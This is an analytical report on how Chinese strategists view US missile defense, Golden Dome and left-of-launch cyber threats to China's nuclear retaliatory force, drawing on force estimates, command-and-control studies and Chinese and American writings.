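# Chinese strategists' views on US cyber and left-of-launch threats to China's nuclear deterrent

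## China's retaliatory force and US plans to stop missiles before launch

China says it keeps nuclear weapons to deter nuclear attack and to retaliate if one comes. For about two decades, Chinese analysts have debated whether the United States could take away China's ability to retaliate by shooting missiles down in flight, destroying them on the ground, or getting into the computers and communication links needed to launch them. American planners call stopping a missile before it flies "left of launch", because it happens before the launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. The term covers cyber, electronic and physical attacks.

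### The force

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The researchers, who work at the Federation of American Scientists, rely mostly on satellite photographs, parades and Pentagon reports because Beijing publishes no figure. Their total is uncertain because they can match the Pentagon's count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos that may not all hold missiles yet.

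Most of the force is on land. Three fields in the northern deserts contain 320 new silos for solid-fuel missiles, and China is adding 30 silos elsewhere for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuel missile. Other intercontinental missiles travel by road on large launch vehicles. In all, 475 launchers could hold missiles able to reach the continental United States, though perhaps only about 300 have missiles assigned. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Commercial satellite images show no widespread loading, but they are not conclusive. China also has six missile submarines with 12 launch tubes each. They are noisier than American and Russian submarines, and even their newest missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. About 20 bombers make up the rest of the force.

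China's force was much smaller when Chinese authors made most of the arguments in the following sections. As late as 2020, the Pentagon put the number of Chinese warheads in the "low-200s." Before the current building program, China had 18 silos for the DF-5. Its first solid-fuel road-mobile intercontinental missile appeared in 2006 and could not reach the continental United States. Chinese authors who wrote about a disarming American strike in those years had a few dozen missiles in mind at most.

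For the American side, the best comparison is in Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Like must go with like here:

| January 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | about 34 |

The United States has six times as many warheads as China in its stockpile and roughly fifty times as many on missiles or at operational bases. China's figure of 34 in the second category is uncertain, since it rests partly on private remarks by US officials. Comparing America's 1,770 deployed warheads with China's total of 620 makes the two forces look far closer than they are, because most of China's are in storage. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would still be only about a quarter of the present US stockpile,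 according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it repeated the pledge in a white paper in November 2025. Under this policy, the main technical problem is survival, because the weapons must be usable after an enemy has struck. Nobody outside the leadership knows how absolute the pledge is. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have in the past privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if someone attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon likewise thinks Beijing might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command. If so, cyber operations could also prompt a nuclear response, since disabling a launch system by software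 is a non-nuclear attack on a nuclear force.

### From warning to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack and carry orders to the weapons. In China, the warning starts with infrared satellites, which can reportedly spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes, according to a Pentagon assessment cited by Kristensen and Korda. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the missile's track. China also has instruments that detect nuclear explosions, so its leaders should be able to tell that a strike has landed even if the warning failed.

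In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, Cunningham (2019) reconstructs China's nuclear chain of command from Chinese military textbooks and newspapers. The Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body, and the Politburo Standing Committee must both authorize any alert or use of nuclear weapons. An order probably passes from the commission's joint operations center to the headquarters of the Rocket Force, the service that runs the land-based missiles, then to a missile base, a brigade, a battalion and finally a launch company. An automated network lets headquarters skip levels. Orders can travel by radio, cable, optical fiber or satellite, and if every link fails, an officer can carry them by hand.

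A crew can act on such an order only after several preparatory steps. China keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles, in regional stores and in a central depot tunneled into the Qinling mountains. Analysts describe six stages between ordinary readiness and firing. In the first four, bases speed up their preparations, go to full readiness, and give designated commanders authority to launch once a formal order arrives. The fifth is a preparatory order with timings and instructions for moving to launch sites. The sixth is the formal order from the Central Military Commission, and only this order permits a launch.

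All this is deliberately slow by American or Russian standards. Specialists distinguish negative control, which ensures that no weapon goes off without authority, from positive control, which ensures that a weapon does go off when the leadership wants it to. Cunningham finds that Chinese leaders have favored negative control whenever the two conflicted. The Central Military Commission took direct command of the missile force in 1967, bypassing the regional commands that ran the other services. China has continued to store its warheads separately from its missiles, even though it probably now has technical locks on the warheads that would make separate storage redundant as a safeguard. There is also no evidence that leaders have authorized officers to fire on their own if Beijing is destroyed. Cunningham attributes this to a long-standing wish among China's leaders to keep strategic weapons,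 nuclear or not, in their own hands. A country that does not plan to shoot first can also accept some delay, provided enough of its force survives.

Storing warheads apart from missiles makes it harder for the force to survive a first strike, and centralizing launch authority means an attacker has to silence fewer people and communication links. The trade-off between control and the ability to retaliate is sharper for submarines, because no officer can carry an order by hand to a submerged boat. The leadership must either rely on radio links or delegate some authority to the crew.

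China may be moving toward faster retaliation. In 2019 Cunningham expected a space-based warning system to be about a decade away, but by early 2025 China likely had five warning satellites, according to the Pentagon. The Pentagon takes these satellites, the new silos and a series of rapid-launch drills as signs that China is moving to an "early-warning counterstrike", which means launching in retaliation once sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Kristensen and colleagues are less sure. They point out that the same equipment would help China disperse its missiles and fire them quickly in a crisis without launching on warning. Hacking that corrupts or cuts off warning data is much more dangerous if China launches on warning, because its sensors and computers must then be right within minutes, whereas a force that waits out an attack needs communication links that survive explosions.

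### Terms of the argument

*Counterforce* is a nuclear or conventional attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons. It serves the wider aim of *damage limitation*, which is reducing the harm those weapons could do by destroying, disabling or intercepting them. The effects of these methods multiply. In a hypothetical case where a first strike destroys nine in ten missiles and interceptors stop eight in ten of the rest, one missile in fifty gets through. An attacker facing 20 missiles would more likely than not avoid being hit at all, but one facing 400 should expect about eight hits, each from a missile carrying at least one warhead. Much of the Chinese debate is about what the real percentages are and whether US leaders would ever trust them.

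*Mutual vulnerability* means that each side could retaliate no matter what the other did first. It can exist without either government admitting it. The United States has never formally accepted mutual vulnerability with China, and Chinese experts often bring up this refusal.

*Entanglement* is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, or of their command systems, so that an attack on one may hit or seem to hit the other. China's clearest example is the DF-26, a road-mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometers that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. China has some 300 launchers for it. Most of them probably have conventional missions, but at least one brigade reportedly trains for both. Each Rocket Force base also commands both conventional and nuclear brigades. A US attack meant only to protect Guam from conventional missiles could therefore cut a command link that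 also served nuclear ones, and Beijing would have to guess whether the United States was targeting its nuclear forces.

### Left of launch in US policy

The idea of stopping missiles before launch became public because of North Korea. After the country's 2013 nuclear test, the Pentagon spoke openly of a "left of launch" program. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the program would use cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack, according to a New York Times report cited by SC Media. Cost was one reason for the program. In a 2014 memo, the heads of the US Army and Navy called the strategy of buying ever more interceptors "unsustainable" and asked for other ways to stop missiles.

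Press reports are the only source for what happened next. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered stepped-up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile program three years earlier, and that a large number of its rockets soon began to explode or veer off course. The story also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017). According to AFP's *Obama launched cyberwar to sabotage NKorea missile program* (2017), the Times based its story on interviews with officials of two administrations and a search of obscure public records. Supporters of the program said it had delayed a North Korean intercontinental missile by years, but the Times itself found no significant gains. Skeptics, as quoted by OODA Loop, attributed the failures to manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence.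 I think the public evidence favors the skeptics, since new missiles often fail without interference and North Korea had just launched three successfully.

In a second case, in 2019, the United States reportedly carried out cyberattacks on Iranian weapons systems after President Trump called off a missile strike on Iran. The cyberattacks were meant to keep Iran from firing at American forces in the region. Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, treat this as an example of left of launch in practice. The reported operations targeted North Korea and Iran, not China.

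The policy itself is better documented. At Congress's request, the Department of Defense set it out in *Declaratory Policy, Concept of Operations, and Employment Guidelines for Left-of-Launch Capability* (2017). The public learned of it in 2018 from The Daily Beast's *Revealed Pentagon push to hack nuke missiles before they launch*. Protect Democracy, a legal group, obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, although some later accounts say it was leaked. The classified annex was almost entirely blacked out.

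In the open part, the Pentagon reserves the right to use "kinetic or non-kinetic measures", meaning measures with or without physical force, against missiles before a war starts if an attack is imminent. Any use of force would probably need the president's approval. Gathering intelligence and developing capabilities would not necessarily count as force, and the Pentagon says this preparation must begin well before a threat appears. Once a war is under way, it considers missile stores, launchers and command-and-control equipment lawful targets.

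The document names no country, and its public part does not mention cyberattack. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association thought the target was North Korea and possibly Iran. Vipin Narang, a nuclear strategist then at MIT, thought the policy would "certainly include" cyberattacks on a missile's guidance or command and control. He also considered the strategy an old one, since counterforce has always meant disabling missiles on the ground and intercepting any that are missed. Panda, in *Pentagon's goal of stopping enemy missiles before they're launched*, called "left of launch" a euphemism for counterforce, but with the difference that covert methods leave the target unsure what still works.

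The Pentagon brought the idea into general policy in two Missile Defense Reviews, its main public statements on missile defense. In 2019 it included attacks on missiles before launch as part of missile defense and tied them to conflict with a rogue state or within a region. In 2022 it grouped such measures with interception as "missile defeat". Both times it said it relied on nuclear deterrence, not homeland interceptors, against Chinese and Russian intercontinental missiles. From Beijing's perspective, that reassurance was incomplete, because a war over Taiwan would be a regional conflict involving missiles such as the DF-26.

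In January 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14186* (2025) began the program now called Golden Dome, a missile shield over the whole country. The order describes earlier homeland defense policy as aimed only at rogue states and at accidental or unauthorized launches. President Trump dropped that limit, and the new shield is to defend against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Its design must include "capabilities to defeat missile attacks prior to launch and in the boost phase", the first minutes of powered flight. A separate item lists "non-kinetic capabilities". The order also commits the United States to guaranteeing its own second-strike force.

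The order does not mention China or use the word "cyber", and its clause on defeating missiles before launch does not specify whose missiles. But the same list of requirements includes defense against peer adversaries, so a Chinese planner could easily read the clause as covering China. By August 2026, Golden Dome had held its first large tests, mainly of command software, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The program had a projected budget of $180 billion, but its funding for 2027 was uncertain.

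### The Chinese authors

This report repeatedly cites Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Wu Riqiang, an academic specialist in nuclear strategy; and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who was formerly based in Beijing and is now in Washington. None of them speaks for the government. Li and Wu are best read as informed participants in a debate that officials can hear. Zhao is best read as an analyst of Chinese thinking who is freer to criticize it and, being in Washington, further from Chinese policymakers.

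Writers at military institutes are closer to the Rocket Force. Their textbooks, such as the 2004 *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, which Cunningham uses, teach officers how the force expects to fight. But a textbook is not an operational order, and an article by a single officer may give only one side of an internal dispute. White papers and statements to treaty conferences are authoritative on the government's position but usually give little detail. In April 2026, for instance, Beijing told the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that command of its nuclear force was "highly centralized", but described only in general terms how that command works.

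## The dispute over missile defense and strikes on China's missiles

Chinese analysts worry about American missile defense mainly because a US first strike could destroy most of China's missiles on the ground, leaving only a few for American interceptors to stop. In *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability*, a chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Zhao traces the worry back to the 1960s, when Washington justified a limited missile defense by pointing to China's new nuclear weapons. The worry grew after 2002, when the United States left the treaty that had limited American and Soviet missile defenses.

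### How a strike and a shield would combine

Suppose, as an illustration, that China has 100 warheads able to reach the United States and that a first strike destroys 90. The United States has 44 interceptors, about as many as it has based in Alaska and California in recent years, and fires four at each of the ten surviving warheads. Each interceptor has a 50% chance of a hit, which is close to the real system's record of success in a little over half of its intercept tests by the end of 2023. A warhead gets through only if all four interceptors miss it, which happens one time in sixteen. On average 0.6 warheads arrive, and the chance that at least one arrives is 48%.

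These hypothetical cases show that small changes to the assumptions make a large difference. Each keeps the 44 interceptors and four shots per target.

| Chinese warheads | Destroyed on the ground | Decoys | Warheads that survive | Warheads that arrive, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | none | 10 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 80% | none | 20 | about 10 |
| 100 | 90% | one per warhead | 10 | about 5 |
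| 400 | 90% | none | 40 | about 30 |

With 400 warheads, 40 survive and the interceptors can engage only 11 of them. Even if the defender dropped the four-shot rule and spread the shots as evenly as possible, about 19 would get through. The 0.6 in the top row also assumes that the four shots fail independently. If whatever fools one interceptor also fools the other three, half of the ten warheads arrive.

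A missile defense system this small is useful only after a very successful first strike. Chinese strategists have therefore debated the US ability to find China's missiles as much as its ability to shoot them down.

### Finding mobile missiles

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, examined the DF-31, the road-mobile missile that China was then introducing. Li assumed that China would have about 20 of them and no effective early warning for the next ten to fifteen years. In a crisis, the launchers would leave their bases and keep driving. A missile from an American submarine 4,000 kilometers away would take 14 minutes to arrive. If a launcher drove at 60 kilometers an hour, it could get at most 14 kilometers away in that time. Because the attacker could not know which way the launcher had gone, it would need several warheads to cover the area. The United States had about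 2,000 warheads on its submarines, or 100 for each Chinese launcher.

Li chose assumptions that favored China, such as launchers already moving and with many roads to choose from. Even under these assumptions, the United States could destroy all 20 launchers if it knew where they were when it fired.

Li proposed keeping the missiles hidden by moving them between concealed sites in peacetime. The United States was planning radar satellites to track such movements continuously, but Li thought fairly simple countermeasures would defeat them. China seems to have designed the missile to travel on ordinary roads. Li estimated from photographs that the loaded launcher weighed 55.7 tonnes, just under the 56.1 tonnes that ordinary Chinese roads allow, and suggested that China had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to stay within that limit.

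Two of Li's assumptions no longer hold, because China now has warning satellites and 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. If the United States aimed all 1,770 of its deployed warheads at these launchers, it would have fewer than four for each.

Chinese military researchers now worry that artificial intelligence will find missiles that radar satellites might have missed. On November 23, 2026, the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing sees AI as making it much harder for its missiles to survive.

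The best-known figure in the review comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from between 15 and 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". That figure does not include the time needed to find a missile. Faster decisions would help against mobile launchers only where location data go out of date while officials deliberate. A launcher moving at 60 kilometers an hour could cover 29 kilometers during a 15-minute decision and the incoming missile's 14-minute flight. Cutting the decision to 90 seconds would reduce that distance to about 16 kilometers.

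In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese journal article on American military AI and strategic stability, the Shanghai academics Ding and Jiang (2025) expect AI to help an attacker in two ways. Software that sorts images and sensor data could expose missile bases and submarines, and better tracking could help interceptors stop whatever China fired in reply. Much of their evidence comes from American publications. They cite a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon program to find hidden missiles, a 2015 article by Austin Long and Brendan Green on intelligence and counterforce, and a University of Missouri project that picked out suspected Chinese air-defense sites in satellite images. They also repeat a claim from a 2020 issue of Aviation Week that AI cut decision time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, which they use to illustrate the pace of battlefield decisions in general.

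None of this shows that the United States can already find mobile missiles. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, makes the same point about the Times review and adds that the review contains no official statement from Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reports that some experts doubt AI will make much difference to conventional attacks. Drones carry too little explosive to destroy hardened silos, and they would have to search enormous areas for launchers and submarines.

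Newspaper surveys of Chinese military writing also have a mixed record. In *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, checked the sources of an earlier Times report that had suggested a major shift in Chinese nuclear doctrine, and found little evidence of one. In 2026 the Times claimed only that researchers are worried, as Ding and Jiang plainly are.

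### How much uncertainty is enough

Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* bases its account of Chinese strategy on the fact that an American president considering a first strike would not know how likely it was to succeed. In Wu's account, China has relied on "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping the other side from being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely. China need not be certain that it could retaliate, but the attacker's doubt has to be large enough to deter.

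Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, estimated China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu used a simplified nuclear exchange model, which calculates what a country could still fire back after a hypothetical first strike. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate had always been "far from assured" and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. In a talk on the same model, *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu (2019) attributed the low standard to China's faith in the taboo against using nuclear weapons and to its leaders' preference for political control over survivability. Wu also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

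A force with a 48% chance of landing a single warhead fails the usual Western standard, but it might be enough by the standard Wu describes, because few presidents would accept nearly even odds of losing a city.

The inference has a weak point, however. China's leaders may have put up with a weak force because they could not yet build a better one. They have since built a much larger force, as one would expect if they had never been content with the old one.

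Li sees coercion as the danger. He describes China's strategy as countering nuclear threats, and thinks leaders are more likely to misjudge their strategic advantage in a crisis than to launch a deliberate nuclear attack. In a later article, summarized by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), Li and Nie Hongyi, a Chinese army officer, considered an American first strike inconceivable. They worried that Washington would feel strong enough to bully China because the United States had moved submarines carrying about 1,000 warheads to the Pacific, had begun to deploy interceptors, and was developing space radar.

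Li and Nie thought China could answer all three cheaply, with camouflage, dummy missiles and devices that help warheads get past defenses. They still feared that American leaders would trust missile defense too much and push a crisis too far, which could happen even if the defense did not work.

Some American writing encouraged the fear. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that the United States could destroy all of China's or Russia's retaliatory forces in a surprise attack. Blair and Yali (2006) published a rebuttal. Li noted the claim mainly because Lieber and Press thought this ability could give American leaders leverage in a crisis.

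### Interceptors and Golden Dome

Zhao (2020), in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, describes Chinese concerns about the interceptors themselves as sincere, widely shared and often confused. The main concern is the Ground-Based Midcourse Defense, the system in Alaska and California built to hit long-range warheads in space. Beijing also objects to regional systems such as THAAD, which the United States sent to South Korea in 2016. Chinese analysts suspect that their radars and interceptors could help defend the American homeland, and they dislike how the systems tie US allies to Washington. Chinese officials rarely say which of these concerns matters most. Zhao finds some of the analysts' accounts inconsistent and a few technically unsound.

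A minority of Chinese experts accept that today's interceptors do not seriously threaten China's deterrent. According to Zhao, mainstream experts fear a much better system in the future. Many experts believe that only financial and technological limits have kept the United States from building one.

Washington has long replied that its homeland interceptors were there to stop North Korean and Iranian missiles. The number of interceptors supported this claim, since having enough for 11 warheads makes sense against a small arsenal but not against China's. But an interceptor based in Alaska can be fired at a missile from North Korea or China, and Zhao points out that Washington never explained how Beijing should tell a defense against North Korea from one that would also work against China. President Trump weakened the reply further in 2019 by promising to destroy any missile launched at the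 United States "anywhere, anytime, anyplace". Chinese experts often cite that remark as evidence of Washington's real aim.

Some American experts doubt that the Chinese believe their own complaints. Zhao thinks the complaints are sincere, even if the concerns behind them may be misplaced.

The Golden Dome order added peer adversaries to the threats that US missile defense is meant to counter, so Washington could no longer use most of its old reply to Chinese objections. In May 2025 Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said the plan had strong offensive implications and urged Washington to drop it. Chinese specialists had long expected such a plan. In 2020 Zhao wrote that American research on space-based interceptors and directed-energy weapons fed suspicions that China was seeing only a small part of the US effort. Space-based interceptors could also defeat the inexpensive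 countermeasures that Li and Nie had in mind, because they could destroy a missile in the first minutes of flight, before it releases its decoys.

China would keep the advantage over American missile defenses for some time. The United States would need 160 interceptors to fire four at each of 40 surviving warheads. If each interceptor again had a 50% chance of hitting, two or three warheads would get through on average, and the chance of at least one getting through would be 92%. China could then add more missiles. Zhao thinks China's economic growth lets it expand its force fast enough to offset any improvement in American defenses.

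After the THAAD dispute, according to the Jamestown Foundation, some Chinese commentators called for more missiles with multiple warheads and for hypersonic weapons, which maneuver at great speed to get past defenses. Others hinted that China should reconsider its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. That would be a large change. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) cites Chinese authors who say that mutual vulnerability has allowed China to keep the pledge.

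Prominent experts also favor "system penetration", or interfering with every part of the American defense network, including its satellites and communications. Zhao warns that Americans may see this as preparation for a much wider military contest. Washington could mistake a Chinese attack on warning satellites for the start of a nuclear strike, even if China meant only to help conventional missiles get through.

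### What drives the buildup

If decoys and some extra missiles can offset current US missile defenses, it is harder to see why China needs hundreds of new silos. Zhao says Beijing has never convincingly linked the silos to those defenses. American defenses improved gradually, whereas the silos appeared suddenly, and the Chinese government said almost nothing about them.

In a report for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Zhao argued that political motives explain much of the expansion. In this account, China's leaders see the United States as hostile to their country's rise and expect a bigger arsenal to make Washington more respectful. Some Americans suspect a more aggressive purpose. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) raises the possibility that Chinese leaders will act more boldly in Asia if they think their nuclear weapons would keep the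 United States out of a war.

Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* gives more weight to the military explanation. A small arsenal can tempt an enemy to try to destroy all of it at once, so a larger one may make both sides safer. The silos make some military sense even when empty. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of the 320 desert silos would use 640, more than a third of deployed US warheads.

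The best-known inside evidence, a speech Xi Jinping gave to the generals of the missile force in December 2012, fits both accounts. Less than three weeks after taking power, Xi called the force a "pillar of our status as a great power" and told the generals to plan for "military intervention by a powerful enemy". The Japan Times (2024) quotes the speech from an official internal summary.

Golden Dome cannot explain silos that China was already building in 2021, though it may explain what China does with them next. Earlier Chinese writing does not explain them well either. In 2015 Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel studied that writing and concluded that China would probably keep its existing strategy, and that a little ambiguity about no first use was helping it avoid an arms race, according to the Belfer Center's summary of their research. Either the threat came to look much worse within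 a few years, or the leadership wanted something the strategists had not been writing about.

A Chinese calculation of how large a nuclear force the country needs would be better evidence. Planners can work out the size of a force meant to survive an American strike and get past American interceptors, and that force should grow or level off as those threats do. Zhao found little in-depth discussion of this in China. An internal study that tied the number of warheads to the number of interceptors would greatly strengthen the military explanation. A goal of matching the American stockpile regardless of what the United States deployed would support the political explanation, as would rapid growth in regional nuclear missiles, which cannot reach the continental United States and so do not help China get past the interceptors that defend it.

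The most direct test of whether missile defense is driving China's nuclear buildup would be American restraint. If Washington acknowledged mutual vulnerability and capped its interceptors, and China kept building at the same pace, it would be hard to keep blaming missile defense. One Chinese expert quoted by Glaser and Fetter (2016) thought that "something must be seriously wrong" if Washington could not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability. Washington has avoided answering, partly because some allies fear that an explicit answer would weaken its promise to protect them.

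## Chinese reactions to left-of-launch operations and cyber intrusion

China can offset missile interceptors by deploying more missiles, because each interceptor stops at most one warhead. More missiles may not help against an intrusion into the command network, where a single fault could prevent all of them from launching.

### Separate and shared failures

Suppose 40 Chinese missiles survive a first strike and each has an independent 20% chance of failing, for example because of a bad engine. On average 32 fire, and the chance that at least 25 fire is above 99%. Now suppose the missiles are perfect but all 40 depend on one network, which has a 20% chance of failing. The average is still 32, but either all 40 fire or none does, so China has a 20% chance of not retaliating at all.

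| Missiles that survive | Chance that none fires if each can fail separately | Chance that none fires if one fault silences all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |
| 40 | practically zero | 1 in 5 |
| 400 | practically zero | 1 in 5 |

The 20% is only an illustration, but the last column stays the same however many missiles China builds. A backup route for the launch order would help much more than extra missiles. If the backup also failed one time in five, and for unrelated reasons, the chance that no order got through would fall to one in 25. China already has several routes for its orders, but outsiders do not know whether one fault could disable more than one of them.

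In 2010 a technical malfunction cut off crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in the United States from 50 intercontinental missiles. Experts at China's National Defense University commented that hackers might deliberately cause a similar breakdown or a much worse one. Tong Zhao and Li Bin describe this reaction in *Entanglement* (2017), a Carnegie Endowment volume.

China's preference for central control probably adds to the problem. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider applies network theory to nuclear command. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of the rest. A network of many small hubs with many paths between them survives damage better, but it costs more and allows less control over who can send what.

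For an American president, the same odds would mean a four-in-five chance that all 40 missiles would launch. Wu Riqiang describes deterrence as resting on the attacker's doubt, and by that standard these odds are ample. But American officials who thought they had reliable access to the network might, rightly or wrongly, put the chance of silencing it far above 20%, and Chinese leaders would have no way of knowing what they believed.

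### What Chinese writers and officials have said

Chinese military publications covered left-of-launch operations before most of the public had heard of them. PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, ran an article on the subject in October 2016, about four months before the New York Times reported on sabotage of North Korean missiles. American officials had already discussed the idea openly. At a Senate hearing in April 2016, an Army general said that cyber operations were part of the Pentagon's "holistic missile defense strategy".

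Zhao and Li cite both the article and the hearing. In 2017, they wrote that it was "no secret to Chinese experts" that Washington was exploring cyber weapons against enemy missiles and nuclear command systems. They said these experts worried about the weapons being used against China. Zhao and Li had read the open literature, interviewed specialists in Beijing and held a closed roundtable with people from the military, the defense industry and research institutes. They promised anonymity, so readers cannot tell how many people held a given view or how senior they were.

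*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a joint Chinese and American study, drew on several years of meetings between the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Li was a co-author, and the group consulted professors at China's National Defense University. The study connected the North Korean case to a change in American cyber policy in 2018, when the Pentagon adopted "defending forward", which means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source. American officials called this defensive and said it included sharing information with partners. The study described the policy as vague enough to allow routine, deep penetration of Chinese systems, and judged that the operations against North Korea influenced Chinese views of what it meant in practice.

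They also wrote that expanding the arsenal with new forces could strengthen China's ability to retaliate, but could also give intruders more ways in and so leave Chinese leaders more anxious than before. If Beijing came to believe that Washington wanted left-of-launch capabilities against China, it might treat any intrusion, whoever was behind it, as an attack on its deterrent.

The Chinese government publicly objected to left-of-launch operations in May 2025, when Xi Jinping visited Moscow. In the official English text of the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments say that Golden Dome gives new impetus to the "left-of-launch defeat of missile weapons" and their supporting infrastructure by kinetic and non-kinetic means. They also accuse unnamed nuclear powers of planning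 a first strike and then using missile defenses against a "radically weakened" retaliatory strike. In *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, Liang (2025) reads this as an allegation that Washington is deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability.

This single sentence is probably the most direct official Chinese objection to left-of-launch operations so far. The word "cyber" does not appear in the statement. Because Russia co-wrote the statement, it is weaker evidence of specifically Chinese thinking.

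Other official comments that month were about space. On May 29, China's Defense Ministry complained of space-based weapons and an arms race in orbit, as the Foreign Ministry had a week earlier. *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren 2025), a review for a US Air Force research institute, nevertheless finds that Chinese government and military sources are particularly worried about "active launch suppression", meaning attacks that keep missiles from being fired. It cites the joint statement, a Foreign Ministry press conference and an article by Guo Xiaobing as evidence.

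Guo directs arms control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is under the Ministry of State Security. According to CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, Guo argues that Golden Dome shows the United States wants left-of-launch (发射左侧) capabilities and that these undermine strategic stability. In a commentary for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, however, Guo concentrates on space weapons and mentions non-kinetic missile defense mainly as a budget item, at $2.4 billion of the $25 billion in initial funding.

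Other Chinese authors, writing in a magazine affiliated with the Foreign Ministry, guessed that Golden Dome's means of interception would include "cyber-electromagnetic systems", along with lasers and space-based interceptors. CSIS attributes such guesses partly to how little Washington has disclosed about the design.

In May 2026, days after Xi met President Trump, China and Russia again criticized the US Golden Dome program in a new joint statement, as Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*.

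There is little public evidence of how Chinese strategists view left-of-launch and cyber threats. Perkovich and colleagues found no official public discussion in China of cyber threats to nuclear command, and the Chinese scholars who did discuss them worked mostly from foreign cases such as Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Secrecy is part of the reason. Zhao and Li note that many Chinese experts who attend international meetings may not know how their country operates its nuclear forces. The limited public discussion therefore does not show that Chinese planners are unconcerned, but outsiders must rely on a few authors, several of whom have worked with American institutions.

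### Why spying can look like preparation for attack

Governments have good reasons to spy on each other's NC3, because doing so can calm a crisis by showing that no launch is under way or give warning by revealing preparations for one. But "when you are in, you are in," as a veteran cyber operator told Perkovich and colleagues, and the access that lets an intruder read a system may also let the intruder damage it.

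Zhao and Li explain why a government that discovers a cyber intrusion might assume the worst. The intruder may know that its access is shallow, but the victim cannot quickly establish how far the access goes and might fear that orders or data are about to change. The victim might also see the intrusion as the first stage of a physical strike, since intelligence from the network could help guide one. Once a government believes that its rival has such tools, it may blame the rival for an ordinary breakdown.

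Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, adds that these fears matter regardless of how well such operations would work. A government that expects to lose control of its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early.

Either side could misread the other. According to Perkovich and colleagues, fear of American plans could push China to spy on American systems to learn what those plans are. Chinese operators assume Washington understands that China's smaller arsenal could not disarm the United States, so they may not expect their spying to cause alarm. American officials would still see it as a grave threat. A third party could also cause a misreading by disguising its attack as another country's. Hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, planted false clues pointing to North Korea, and investigators later traced the attack to Russia.

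Many of the systems that support nuclear forces also have other users, so an intruder's purpose is harder to judge. As a dispute over China's official clock shows, neither the victim nor anyone else can conclude much about that purpose from the target alone.

In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of a three-year campaign to break into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The center supplies precise time to banks, power grids, transport, communications and the military, and it supports BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. A Chinese trade outlet warned of "unimaginable" consequences for financial markets, power grids, railways and military systems if someone hijacked the signal. The NSA declined to comment.

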